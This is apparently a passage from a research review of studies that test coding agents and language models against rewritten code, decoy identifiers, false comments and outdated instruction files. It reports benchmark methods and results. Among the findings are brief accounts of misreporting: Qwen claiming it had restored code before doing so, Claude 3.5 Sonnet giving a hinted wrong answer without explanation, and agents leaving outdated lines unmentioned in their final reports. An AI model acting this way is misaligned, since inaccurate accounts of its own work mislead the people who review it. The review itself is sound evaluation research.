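| Tasks | 54, from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro | All 500 in SWE-bench Verified | 25, from two Java projects |
| Runs per task and condition | 20 | 1, judging by the scores | 10 |
| Average change in score | Loss of about 2 points | Loss of 17 points | None detected |

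### Fourteen rewrites and planted dead code

Mahmud and colleagues use 14 rewrites. Nine restate existing code, for example by swapping the two branches of an `if` and negating its condition, replacing a `for` loop with a longer equivalent, renaming a local variable or splitting a string in two. The other five add code that does nothing, such as a condition that is always true.

Two of those five rewrites plant decoys. A language model picks out method names and phrases from the bug report. One rewrite adds a method with one of those names to a class but never calls it, and the other stores one of the phrases in a variable that the program never uses. In the timeout example, a function unrelated to waiting times might gain the line `label = "gives up immediately"`. An agent that searched the repository for those words would find that function.

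A program builds each variant at random in four steps:

1. It draws three of the 14 rewrites.
2. For each rewrite, it draws a probability between 0 and 1 and includes each source file with that probability. One variant may therefore have changes in a few files and another in most of the repository.
3. In each included file, it rewrites 70% of the places where the rewrite fits.
4. For each decoy rewrite, it draws up to five words or phrases from the bug report.

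In the median task, the rewrites targeted 6.9% of the lines of code on SWE-bench Verified and 7.7% on SWE-bench Pro, not counting the lines they added.

Each variant gets only three rewrites, so at most about 40% of variants contain a decoy. Mahmud and colleagues don't break down their results by rewrite, so the averages can't show how much harm decoys do on their own. If decoys had caused the entire average loss, variants that contained them would have lost about 5.5 points.

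### Small losses and an unstable ranking

Mahmud and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3.6-27B in two scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line. OpenCode adds tools for searching and editing, and lets the agent pass parts of the job to other agents. They tested each model and scaffold pair on two benchmarks, for a total of 16 configurations.

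The pass rate fell in 13 of the 16 configurations, and in six of those the 95% interval for the change excluded zero. Chance alone would produce about one such interval. On individual tasks, the pass rate fell 144 times and rose 79 times across all configurations, a split that would almost never occur if the rewrites had no effect. The rewrites therefore almost certainly lower the pass rate, but only by a small amount.

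| Mean loss in percentage points | mini-SWE-agent, Verified | OpenCode, Verified | mini-SWE-agent, Pro | OpenCode, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four models | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Most affected model | 2.7 (MiniMax) | 5.5 (Qwen) | 6.7 (Opus) | 4.2 (Kimi) |
| Average of the other three | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 3.5 |

With OpenCode on SWE-bench Pro, all four models lost at least 2 points. In each of the other three settings, a different model accounted for about half or more of the combined loss. Qwen lost the least of the four with mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, only 0.2 points, but the most with OpenCode. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus lost the most with mini-SWE-agent and the least with OpenCode. Mahmud and colleagues call this a "jagged" frontier and conclude that robustness depends on the combination of model, scaffold and codebase.

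Some of this reshuffling may be noise. The researchers compare the estimated losses without testing whether the differences are larger than chance would produce. If an agent solved each of 28 tasks 80% of the time, chance alone could make two estimates of the same loss differ by up to about 7 points. The real margin is smaller because the agents nearly always passed some tasks, but Qwen's two results on SWE-bench Verified are only 5.3 points apart. The models also faced different code, because each picked the words for its own decoys. Whatever the cause, an agent's rank in one setup doesn't reliably predict its rank in another.

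The evidence that the simpler scaffold is more robust is weaker still. Agents lost less with mini-SWE-agent on both benchmarks, but the gaps of half a point on SWE-bench Verified and 1.8 points on SWE-bench Pro could be chance.

### Large swings on a few tasks

Opus's score fell by between 35 and 50 points on each of the three tasks that account for most of its 6.7-point mean loss. The 50-point drop was on a task from Element Web, a chat application written mainly in TypeScript. The rewrites work only on Python, and a project needed just one suitable Python file to qualify for the study, so the code the agent had to fix was probably unchanged. Decoys in the Python files could still have cluttered the agent's searches, but that doesn't adequately explain such a large drop. Without this task, the mean loss would be 5.0 points.

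Other tasks became easier. On a task from the plotting library seaborn, the pass rate rose by 55 points for MiniMax in OpenCode and by 35 for Qwen in mini-SWE-agent. A gain of 55 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The rewrites may have helped the agent find the files that needed the fix.

### Higher costs and detours

The rewrites raised costs more consistently than they lowered pass rates. Among successful runs on SWE-bench Verified, the average cost rose in all eight configurations, by 4.0% to 22.9%, and every interval excluded zero. On SWE-bench Pro, successful runs with OpenCode cost 8.8% to 12.6% more, while those with mini-SWE-agent cost about the same as before. The number of steps on SWE-bench Verified never rose by more than 9.9%, which means much of the extra cost came from agents reading or writing more text at each step.

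Opus in mini-SWE-agent took fewer steps on the altered code than on the original in every SWE-bench Verified task (19.8% fewer on average), but wrote more than twice as much per step. On SWE-bench Pro, the number of steps barely changed. The drop on every Verified task is surprising because the rewrites affected success so unevenly. Something else may have differed between the clean and altered runs, such as when they took place.

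Mahmud and colleagues also read 20 trajectories. Besides the search that decoys threw off, the agent that reverted the changes and the test failure blamed on a split string, they describe several detours:

- Opus worked out what the always-true conditions in the web browser qutebrowser meant, then removed them as part of its fix. Each extra edit was another chance to break something.
- MiniMax avoided the rewritten core files of the same project and looked for the information elsewhere, so it took longer to find the bug.
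- Qwen decided to restore the original code of the plotting library Matplotlib and reported several times that it had done so before it actually did.

In another run, Opus opened rewritten code repeatedly and never mentioned it. The researchers chose most of the runs for striking features such as large losses, and found eight of them by having a model screen 115 failed runs for signs that the rewrites had interfered. The runs are therefore examples of what can happen and can't be used to estimate how often it does.

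### Repositories that demand more reading

Li and colleagues set out to make agents read more. In 53.8% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that GPT-5 solved, it had opened only one file, so a high score on this benchmark may require little understanding of how files fit together. The researchers made three changes:

- **Hidden imports.** The file that needs the fix no longer imports outside libraries directly. Each import passes through a chain of four proxy files.
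- **Lookalike files.** The file that needs the fix gets a new name. A folder takes over the old name and loads the renamed file, so the rest of the program still works. Near-copies with small errors sit beside the real file, but the program never runs them.
- **Moved constants.** Fixed values in the code move to separate data files.

The second and third changes would give the timeout example a layout like this:

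```text
net/timeouts/__init__.py     loads timeouts_core.py
net/timeouts_core.py         the real function
net/timeouts_base.py         a near-copy that never runs
net/dependency_1.json        holds the number 500
```

The one-line fix still works, but only in `timeouts_core.py`. Editing `timeouts_base.py` has no effect, and an agent that finds the right file must still open another file to learn that the function multiplies by 500.

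Li and colleagues ran eight models in mini-SWE-agent:

| Model | Pass rate, original | Pass rate, altered | Files opened, original | Files opened, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 78.2% | 65.4% | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.2% | 63.2% | 2.2 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.6% | 54.4% | 17.3 | 24.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.0% | 52.0% | 4.7 | 14.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 69.2% | 42.6% | 4.7 | 26.9 |
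| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 67.8% | 53.4% | 2.5 | 11.9 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 49.0% | 2.8 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.4% | 18.2% | 1.7 | 7.1 |
| Average | 66.8% | 49.8% | 4.8 | 13.2 |

Every model lost at least 12 points. With 500 tasks, chance could explain a difference of at most about 6 points, so these losses are real even with one run per task. In an earlier version of the study with 158 tasks, Li and colleagues also found that altered repositories consistently lowered performance.

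The researchers then ran an ablation, testing each change separately. Each one lowered the pass rate, and all three together lowered it further than any single change. The researchers conclude that the three changes remove different kinds of help. The ablation doesn't isolate the effect of decoys, though, because the change that adds lookalike files also renames the real file and puts a folder in its place.

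Because the altered tasks require more reading, Li and colleagues present them as a measure of how well agents reason across files, not as a test of robustness to obfuscated code. Agents were limited to 250 steps in both conditions, so some may have run out after using more steps to read.

On altered repositories, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 spent a larger share of each run exploring before their first edit. After reading or searching, they were more likely to keep exploring and less likely to start editing. The researchers believe the agents found more information but failed to organise it.

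They tested this idea on new tasks built from the altered repositories, such as restoring an erased link in a chain of imports. GPT-5 completed 11.1% of those chains. A hint that described the general layout without naming any of the repository's files raised the completion rate to 81.9%. This is good evidence that the agent had not understood the layout, but these tasks are puzzles about the layout itself, so the hint might help less with ordinary bugs. Having one agent first summarize the repository for another also improved results for all four models tested.

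The average success rate across the new tasks was 25.3%. This is not comparable with the earlier 66.8%, because most of the new tasks no longer involve fixing the original bug. The exception is a group of 70 bugs whose reference fixes change more than one file. On these, the average pass rate fell from 34.8% on the original code to 17.9% on the altered code. The 17-point loss is the same as on the full benchmark, but for this group it is about half of the original pass rate.

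### Consistent renaming in Java projects

Drăgoi renamed classes, methods and variables throughout the parts of a project that mattered to each task, about 900 names per task on average. Unlike Mahmud and colleagues, he also renamed methods that the grading tests call, so he had to change the tests in exactly the same way. He did this in two passes:

1. In the first pass, a language model suggests new names with similar meanings, based on what each class, method or variable does. The renaming tool tries the suggestions in order until one doesn't clash with an existing name, and saves each old name with its replacement.
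2. In the second pass, the tool starts again from the original code and adds the grading tests. It then applies the saved names without consulting the model. The difference between the two renamed versions is a set of grading tests with the new names.

A model also updates the names in the task description, with instructions to change nothing else. For example, if `retry_timeout` became `attempt_delay`, the code, the hidden tests and any mention in the bug report would all use `attempt_delay`. The tool leaves some names unchanged because something outside the Java code, such as a database or a web framework, may depend on them. The renaming sometimes caused compilation errors. Claude Code fixed these, and a person checked the fixes.

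Each task had three altered versions, each adding a change to the one before. The first had only new names. The second also had rewritten control flow, such as `for` loops turned into `while` loops. The third also had reordered methods, using whichever of ten random orders moved them furthest in total. Adding the changes cumulatively saved money, but the results can't show how agents handle rewritten control flow or reordered methods when names are unchanged.

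Drăgoi ran Claude Code, mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, on all 25 tasks and Codex, with GPT-5.1-codex, on 24. These are the average scores out of 100:

| Version | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.7 | 87.6 |
| New names | 92.3 | 87.2 |
| New names and control flow | 91.3 | 88.8 |
| New names, control flow and method order | 91.8 | 87.7 |

None of the differences in average score was statistically significant. A separate test, which ranked the four versions within each task, found that Claude Code did better on the fully altered version than on the original (*p* = 0.037). Drăgoi suggests that unfamiliar code led the agent to explore more and so find more relevant information. Almost all of the gain in average score came from having fewer runs that scored zero because the code didn't compile. These made up 4.1% of Claude Code's runs on the original code and 1.6% to 2.8% on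 the altered versions. Among runs that compiled, its average score changed by less than 0.2 points.

Both agents showed weak signs of exploring more on the fully altered version, running about 14% more searches and reading about 15% more lines. Only Claude Code's increase in lines read was statistically significant, and only narrowly (*p* = 0.048, 13 tasks). Costs stayed within 7% of those for the original code. The amount of input text Codex used varied more from run to run. In one task, it varied more than tenfold across ten runs on the fully altered version, although all ten got the same score.

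### How much the Java study could have missed

Drăgoi warns that he saw no difference but can't prove there is none, because the agents varied so much from run to run. He also tested for equivalence, defined as each task's average score staying within 2.5 points of the original. Scores met that standard for 19 of 25 tasks with Claude Code and 13 of 24 with Codex. Results for the other tasks were inconclusive.

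About 6.5% of Codex's runs scored zero. If these runs were spread evenly over the tasks, they alone could shift the average difference between two versions by about 4 points either way by chance. A loss of 2 points, like the average in Mahmud and colleagues' study, could easily have gone unnoticed.

The scoring also makes some failures hard to see. Drăgoi scores each task by the share of tests that pass, and most of his tasks have between 100 and 400 tests. Suppose two of 200 tests check the bug. An agent that leaves the bug in place but breaks nothing else loses 1 point, well within the 2.5-point limit. Some failures lower the score far more, because the tests for a new feature won't compile if the agent hasn't added it. Still, a steady score is weaker evidence of robustness here than a steady pass rate would be.

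### Familiar names and memorised repositories

Agents may also rely on names they remember from training. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested this on SWE-bench Verified with four kinds of change. They reworded the issue text, replaced the project's own names, reordered definitions within files and rewrote the code around the bug. To replace the names, they placed a translator between the agent and the unchanged repository. The agent sees `LedgerSuite` where the code has `QuerySet`, and the translator converts the agent's commands back to the real names.

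With all four changes, pass rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points across four models in mini-SWE-agent. The researchers tested each change separately with three of the models:

| Change | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue text reworded | 0.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| Names replaced | −7.4 | −6.4 | −6.0 |
| Definitions reordered | −1.6 | −3.4 | −0.8 |
| Code around the bug rewritten | −1.2 | −2.2 | −2.8 |
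| All four | −8.4 | −11.2 | −6.0 |

New names caused the largest losses for every model. The losses from reordered definitions and rewritten code are similar in size to those Mahmud and colleagues found. More than 80% of the agents' additional actions went into exploring the repository. In one task from the web framework Django, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix.

Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to memorization. In a separate experiment, they showed models each issue piece by piece, without giving them access to the code. People judged whether the answers contained details that the models had not yet seen. For every model, they found signs of this in more than 65% of the tasks. Some of these details may have been good guesses, since an issue often hints at which file is at fault.

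They also ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks that it could not have memorised because they were created after its release. It solved 17.27% of them with or without the changes. This fits their explanation, but it is weak evidence because the model solved so few tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the same model lost about a quarter of its successes. A similar drop on the new tasks would be a loss of four or five, which chance could easily hide.

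The new names may also have been less informative. A programmer can infer something about what a class does from "Query" that they can't infer from "Ledger". Drăgoi's replacements were meant to keep the original meanings, which could be one reason his agents coped with them.

### Why the results differ

Mahmud and colleagues and Li and colleagues offer the most useful comparison, because both ran closely related models in mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified. MiniMax M2.5 lost 2.7 points under Mahmud and colleagues' small rewrites, while MiniMax-M2.7 lost 12.8 under Li and colleagues' changes, which required more reading to make a fix. The two Qwen 3.6 models lost 0.2 points in the first test and 14.4 in the second. Since the scaffold and benchmark are the same, the kind of change most likely explains the gap. The small rewrites leave the faulty function in its usual file, where an agent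 can find it by name, whereas Li and colleagues' changes make the agent get past a folder and several lookalikes to reach it.

The choice of tasks may also contribute, because agents may handle altered code better when the underlying task is easy for them. Mahmud and colleagues used 28 SWE-bench Verified tasks that Opus had already solved, while Li and colleagues used all 500.

Mahmud and colleagues found a small average loss and Drăgoi found no detectable loss, but these results barely conflict because the noise in Drăgoi's scores could hide a small loss. His tasks also came from two Java projects that models have probably seen less often than the popular Python projects in SWE-bench, so the agents may have had less memorized knowledge to lose.

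Drăgoi credits his agents' steady results to their ability to explore the code and test their fixes, but the agents in the other studies could do the same, so this can't explain why his did better. He found no loss in his Claude Code runs, which mainly used Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the same model lost 12 points on Li and colleagues' altered repositories. To find out how much of that gap comes from the changes themselves, testers would have to apply both sets of changes to the same tasks, with the same agent and scoring.

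## Do misleading comments and outdated documentation mislead agents?

Comments and documentation can be false, often because someone changed the code without updating them, whereas the rewrites and decoys described above only made code harder to read. When testers added false text, language models became about a fifth less accurate at predicting a program's output without running it. Agents in real repositories also acted on outdated instructions, in one case in nearly every run, but they still fixed almost every bug.

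### False text in short programs

*CodeCrash* (Lam, Wang and colleagues, 2025) asked 17 language models what short Python programs would return for a given input. The models, which date from 2024 and early 2025 and include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, could not run the programs. Of the 1,279 questions, 800 use small functions that an older model wrote for an existing benchmark, and 479 use people's solutions to puzzles from the practice site LeetCode.

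The researchers removed any existing comments and then inserted false text in one of three forms:

- **False comments** describe working lines as unused, redundant or without effect.
- **False print messages** make the same kind of claim in commands that print text when the program runs.
- **Wrong hints** are comments that give a plausible but incorrect return value.

GPT-4o wrote the false text, and the researchers checked it. Here is one program, with its variables renamed and two of its six false comments reworded:

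```python
def minimumCost(text):
    cost = 0
    for pos in range(1, len(text)):
        if text[pos] != text[pos - 1]:
            cost += min(pos, len(text) - pos)  # This line has no effect.
    return cost  # The result is always zero, whatever the input.
```

The program compares each character with the one before it and adds a cost wherever the two differ. In `minimumCost('0011')`, they differ once, at a cost of 2, so the correct answer is 2. A model that relies on the last comment will answer 0. In the version with a hint, the last line ends with `# The return value is 3` instead. In both versions, a careful reader can tell from the code that the added text is false.

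Accuracy fell by an average of 23.2% of its original value when the models answered at once, and by 13.8% when they reasoned step by step. These averages aren't purely about false text. In an earlier version of the study with the same 23.2% average, Lam and colleagues give half the weight to programs with renamed variables, convoluted conditions and dead code. With the study's own weights, false text alone lowered accuracy by about 22% for immediate answers and 12% for step-by-step ones. The losses by type were:

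| Inserted text | Loss when answering at once | Loss when reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|
| False comments | 13.5 points (24.1%) | 11.0 points (14.9%) |
| False print messages | 13.3 points (23.6%) | 14.6 points (19.6%) |
| Wrong hints | 11.1 points (19.7%) | 4.6 points (6.2%) |

With so many questions, chance can't explain average losses of this size. But the clean programs had no comments, and the study didn't test harmless ones, so some of the loss may come from the extra text itself rather than its misleading content. Extra text is a poor explanation for the loss from hints, since a single short line was enough to lower accuracy.

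Models differed in which kind of false text harmed them most. On the LeetCode programs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 7 points to false comments and 32 to wrong hints, while Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 34 and 13. The ranking of these two models by points lost therefore depends on which kind of false text a test uses.

### What step-by-step reasoning changed

Reasoning step by step raised the models' average accuracy on clean programs from about 57% to 78% and made wrong hints much less harmful. Its effect on the other two kinds of false text looks better in relative terms than in percentage points. The loss from false comments shrank by only 2.5 points, and the loss from print messages grew slightly, partly because the models had more correct answers to lose.

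Print messages may have become more harmful because they are part of what the program does, so a model that works through the program line by line has to process them. Lam and colleagues found that models often treated the messages as facts about the code in their reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, traced a program correctly, then repeated a printed claim that the function outputs an empty list and gave an empty list as its answer.

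Other models made the same mistake without mentioning the false hint. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, correctly traced one program to the value 4, then reported 3, the number in the hint, without explaining the change.

Lam and colleagues found that telling three models to ignore comments in the LeetCode programs had limited benefit. When the models answered at once, the instruction changed accuracy on programs with false comments by at most 2 points. It worked better with step-by-step reasoning, especially for DeepSeek-V3, whose accuracy rose from 70% to 82%, still 10 points below its score on clean programs.

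When the researchers reversed the question, giving models the output and asking for an input that would produce it, false comments slightly raised average accuracy. Many inputs can produce the same output, and the comments seem to have steered models towards easy ones. In one case, GPT-4o first failed to find a suitable input. When false comments suggested that most of the operations had no effect, it chose a correct input that avoided those operations, which raised its score without improving its understanding of the program.

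### A reasoning model that could not settle

The researchers also tested three models trained to reason at length before answering: o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. They ran o3-mini at two levels of effort. These are the results on the LeetCode programs, with one answer per question:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Loss with false comments | Loss with wrong hints | Average reasoning tokens, clean | Average reasoning tokens, wrong hints |
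|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 99.0% | 12.3 points | 19.6 points | 240 | 330 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 100.0% | 5.6 points | 28.4 points | 1,084 | 3,767 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.8% | 2.7 points | 0.6 points | 906 | 2,597 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.0% | 4.6 points | 1.0 points | 1,518 | 3,713 |

DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B almost always rejected the hints, but used more than twice as many tokens doing so. For o3-mini, extra reasoning effort made false comments less harmful but wrong hints more harmful. More reasoning therefore doesn't always help, because the model can use it to look for reasons the hint might be right.

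In four of the 479 LeetCode questions, QwQ-32B's reasoning ran out of control. In the case Lam and colleagues describe in detail, the correct answer was −1 and the hint gave 12. The model computed −1 and got the same result when it checked. Then its reasoning turned to the hint. It went through the program several more times, always reaching −1, and began searching the input, which contained 3, 4 and 5, for numbers that add up to 12. It finally wrote that it was confused and repeated "Hmm" thousands of times until it reached the length limit, after more than 32,000 tokens.

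In their conference slides, Lam and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the model's tendency to justify the hint and its commitment to its own reasoning. That explanation fits the transcript, but four cases are too few to establish the cause. Hints lowered QwQ-32B's accuracy by only one point overall, so the failures had very little effect on it. They mainly increased computing time, which an accuracy score does not measure.

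### Results for newer models

*TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kinds of change to programs from two other practice sites, GeeksforGeeks and HackerRank. The average decline across 26 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, was 14.1%, which is smaller than in CodeCrash. Newer models may account for only part of the improvement, because the programs and prompts also differ.

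The average also combines strong and weak models, so it is a poor guide to the best ones. On clean questions about what programs do, ten of the 26 models scored above 90% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 87.9%. The other 15, which include models as old as GPT-3.5, scored between 29% and 64%. As in CodeCrash, the average also combines results for false text with results for renamed variables and dead code. Neither evaluation includes a model released in 2026, so neither can show how much accuracy today's models would lose.

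### Wrong documentation and missing documentation

Deleting an outdated line of documentation is sensible if wrong documentation is worse than none. Macke and Doyle's 2024 paper, *Testing the Effect of Code Documentation on Large Language Model Code Understanding*, supports that view. They tested models that worked from the text alone and found that incorrect documentation greatly hindered the models' understanding of code, while missing or incomplete documentation made no significant difference.

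Instruction files may affect agents more than any other documentation, because scaffolds such as Claude Code load them at the start of every session. These files also go out of date. Mehtiyev and colleagues cite Treude and Baltes, who ran an automatic checker on the instruction files of 356 repositories and flagged possibly outdated references to code in 23.0% of them. Some of the flagged references may be harmless. Mehtiyev and colleagues also cite evidence that some instruction files never change after they are created and that edits to others mostly add lines, so old errors could survive.

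### Three outdated lines in real repositories

Mehtiyev and colleagues searched GitHub for instruction files that tell the agent to use a path that no longer exists. They considered only active projects with working tests, and required that the files had moved rather than disappeared, so that a corrected version of the line was possible. Three lines met all their conditions:

- **A test command.** In pyflow, a tool for analysing Python programs, `AGENTS.md` gives `pytest tests/ifds` as the command for one group of tests. Those tests moved to `tests/analysis/ifds` in July 2026.
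- **A code location.** In cog, a tool for packaging machine-learning models, the instructions name `python/cog/base_predictor.py` as the home of an important interface. The interface is now in `predictor.py`.
- **A procedure.** In aghub, a project written in Rust, `CLAUDE.md` lists the steps for adding a new component and places its code in a folder that has since moved to a separate package.

Each line was correct when written and stayed in place through later edits to the file (13 edits in cog's case).

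The researchers then planted 22 small bugs, such as a reversed condition, that the projects' own tests could catch. Roughly half of the bug reports named the faulty function, and the rest described only the general area. Claude Code, using either Claude Haiku 5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.5, worked on each bug with the outdated line, with the corrected line and with no line, while the code stayed the same. With five to seven repeats, this came to 732 runs.

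| Line in the instruction file | Version | Runs that used the old path | Runs that fixed the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | Outdated | 78 of 80 | 79 of 80 |
| | Corrected | 0 of 80 | 79 of 80 |
| | Removed | 1 of 80 | 79 of 80 |
| Code location | Outdated | 0 of 84 | 84 of 84 |
| | Corrected | 0 of 84 | 84 of 84 |
| | Removed | 0 of 84 | 84 of 84 |
| Procedure | Outdated | 55 of 80 | 79 of 80 |
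| | Corrected | 0 of 80 | 77 of 80 |
| | Removed | 20 of 80 | 79 of 80 |

The agents fixed the bug in 724 of the 732 runs, and their success rate didn't depend on the version of the line. Measuring only the pass rate would have shown no effect, even though the outdated test command changed what agents did in almost every run.

### When agents followed the old path

Agents used an outdated line of documentation when their task required what it described. Every bug in pyflow required running the tests, so nearly every agent ran the documented command. The bugs in cog were in the package that the outdated path points to, but no task required the file named in that path. The researchers chose these six bugs to see whether an outdated line would distract an agent that didn't need it, and it did so in 0 of 84 runs. This doesn't show that a wrong code location is harmless when an agent relies on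 it to find a file.

The aghub results show most clearly how the bug report influenced agents. When the report described only the general area, agents went to the old folder in 39 of 40 runs. When it named the function, Haiku searched for the name and used the old folder in only 4 of 20 runs. Sonnet still went there in 12 of 20, although the report also named the module that now contains the function. Correct information in the task therefore did not always override an outdated line in the file.

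Deleting that line reduced the problem, but in 20 of the 80 runs without the line, agents guessed the old folder from the project's layout and still looked there. Only correcting the line prevented this in every run.

The agents almost never said why they tried the old path. In the 133 runs that used it, they mentioned the instruction file beforehand only twice. A person reading the trajectory would see an agent look in the wrong folder but could not tell that the instruction file was the cause. The researchers could attribute the behaviour to the line because the results were so different when it was corrected or deleted.

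### Tests that checked nothing

The outdated test command was more troublesome than an ordinary wrong turn, because its failure looked like a success. When pytest can't find the folder it is told to test, it runs no tests and reports an error. But agents often shorten long output by passing it to `tail`, a program that shows only the last few lines:

```text
pytest tests/ifds | tail
```

By default, the shell reports only whether the last program in a pipeline succeeded. Here that program is `tail`, which succeeds even if the command before it fails. The scaffold therefore recorded the failed command as successful in 64 of the 80 runs with the outdated command.

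The evidence of failure was usually still visible. In all 40 of Sonnet's runs, the output of the first such call included a message that the folder was missing and no tests had run. In 16 of the 38 runs in which Haiku used the old path, it also discarded error messages, which removed the clearest sign that something was wrong.

In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the agent's first check of its fix ran no tests. This never happened with the corrected command. The empty checks did no damage here, probably because the bugs were small and the first fix was usually right. On a harder bug, an agent that mistook the empty result for a pass could submit a broken fix. The study's near-perfect success rate is therefore weak evidence about how an outdated test command would affect performance on harder bugs.

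### Two extra calls, compared with what?

The researchers also counted tool calls, the individual searches, edits and commands in a run. For the test command, the typical run looked like this:

| Test command in the file | Sonnet, tool calls | Sonnet, tokens | Haiku, tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated | 7.8 | 195,000 | 16.0 |
| Corrected | 5.8 | 152,000 | 18.2 |
| Removed | 7.8 | 222,000 | 14.0 |

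Sonnet made about two more calls with the outdated command than with the corrected one, an increase of a third. The difference appeared in seven of the eight tasks, but it was no longer statistically significant after Mehtiyev and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. They also label the analysis exploratory because they added it after fixing the study's plan. Haiku's typical run was shorter with the outdated command, but its runs varied so much that this difference means little, and the researchers detected no effect on its effort.

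Sonnet also needed 7.8 calls when the file had no test command. By that measure, the outdated command was no worse than none, and the two-call gap reflects how much a correct command helps. In Macke and Doyle's result, by contrast, wrong documentation did harm and missing documentation did not. The results probably differ because an agent without a test command has to search for the right one, and an agent with a wrong command does the same search a little later. A model that answers from the text alone can't search, so wrong text can mislead it more than missing text would.

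The number of calls doesn't account for empty checks, though. If an agent makes as many calls with the outdated line as without it, but some of those calls are for tests that never run, the outdated line is still worse than no line.

In aghub, the outdated procedure added about two calls for both models when the bug report was general. It added almost none when the report named the function, even though Sonnet often visited the old folder. These comparisons are exploratory too. Two extra calls matter little in one run, but the file loads in every session, so they recur whenever a task leads an agent to the same line. Nobody has measured how often that happens in ordinary work.

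### Recovery without repair

In 130 of the 133 runs that used an old path, agents went on to run the right tests or reach the current folder, typically within two to four calls. Most searched the repository after the old path failed.

The agents were much less likely to report the mismatch that the researchers were studying, and only 21 of the 133 final reports mentioned it. Timing seems to have made a difference. When the bug report named the function, Sonnet usually ran into the bad command while checking its fix, and it mentioned the missing test folder in 17 of 20 runs. With a general report, it ran into the command earlier, while reproducing the bug, and mentioned the folder in none of 20 runs. The researchers did not assign the two kinds of report at random, so other differences between the bugs could explain part of the gap.

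No agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs, and none suggested correcting the outdated line. In 22 of its aghub runs, Haiku pointed out other outdated parts of the file and often added that it had left them alone because they weren't part of the bug. Leaving the file unedited is defensible, since the agents had a bug to fix and many maintainers would object to unrequested edits. It would be reasonable to expect a sentence about the outdated text in the final report, but most runs didn't include one.

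Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest several safeguards but did not test them. When loading an instruction file, a scaffold could check that the paths in it exist. The shell setting `pipefail` would make a command like the one above report failure. Agents could also treat a test run with no tests as a failed check.

The study covers three lines, each a different kind of instruction in a different project with its own set of bugs. The different results for the command, the location and the procedure could therefore come from the projects or the bugs as much as from the kind of instruction. Both models also come from one company and ran in one scaffold. Because the same tasks ran with all three versions, the study shows that outdated lines can change an agent's behaviour without lowering its pass rate in these cases. The rates of 78 in 80 and 55 in 80 are not estimates for instruction files in general.

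### Why agents recovered and models did not

The agents acted on false text at least as readily as the models in CodeCrash did, but they had a way to discover the mistake. A model in CodeCrash gives one answer, and if a comment misleads it, that answer is wrong. An agent that tries to run tests in a missing folder gets a message that the folder is missing, and can look elsewhere before it submits. Given a CodeCrash question, an agent could run `minimumCost('0011')` and see that it returns 2.

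This protection works only if running something exposes the falsehood. A nonexistent path is easy to catch this way, but the false comment in the timeout example, `# timeout in seconds`, is harder. An agent that believes the comment will set a minimum wait of 1. It will probably also expect 1 in the test it was asked to add, so the test will pass despite the mistake. The agent could discover the error only from the calling code.

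The failed runs in *AgentPerturb* fit this explanation. In those runs, the agent's most common first error was accepting a corrupted value, and a wrong number rarely produces an error message. An instruction file that requires an outdated coding style is similar, since code in the wrong style still runs.

Part of the agents' success may come from better models rather than the ability to run code. The agents used models from 2026, while the 17 main models in CodeCrash date from 2024 and early 2025. Even in CodeCrash, DeepSeek-R1 lost less than 4 points to any kind of false text without running anything. Only an experiment that tested the same model with and without the ability to run code could show how much of the success comes from the model.

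### False comments in whole repositories

A direct test would be to plant false comments throughout a repository, run agents on its tasks and compare the results with those from the unmodified repository. Such experiments seem scarce. Mahmud and colleagues, Li and colleagues and Drăgoi all changed code in real repositories, but none planted false comments.

*XYEval* (2026) tests a similar problem on tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, but puts the false text in the request rather than the code. Bug reports often include the user's own guess about the cause, for example that a certain variable might be empty at a certain line. *XYEval* separates this guess from the description of the bug and replaces only the guess with a misleading one written by a model. Adding the misleading guess without removing the original would leave the agent with two conflicting guesses.

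When testers plant a false comment in a real repository, there may already be a correct comment about the same function a few lines away. An agent that ignores the false comment may have checked it against the code, or may just have read the correct comment first. Testers would have to find and record these correct comments, or remove them from both the clean and altered versions of the repository.

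Researchers could also use two kinds of false comment to test whether running code protects agents from being misled. In the timeout example, `# returns 500 on the first attempt` is false, and a single call to the function shows this. The comment `# timeout in seconds` is also false, but calling the function does not reveal the unit. If agents reject the first comment and believe the second, their resistance to false text comes mainly from running code. If they reject both, they must also be reading the calling code, and the trajectories should show them opening `net/client.py` before they make the fix.

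## What do agents do when instructions conflict?

When two instructions conflict, an agent has to go against one of them, even though both may come from people entitled to give them. Whether a run counts as a success therefore depends on which instruction the testers think should take priority. Tests that add an irrelevant paragraph avoid this problem because the right answer stays the same and the agent should ignore the addition. Two studies put a written rule into a repository whose code does something else, and in both, agents followed the rule in most cases. Xu and Wu count this as a mistake because they treat the rule as outdated, while Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, count it as a success because they treat the rule as the new plan.

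### What the published priorities leave open

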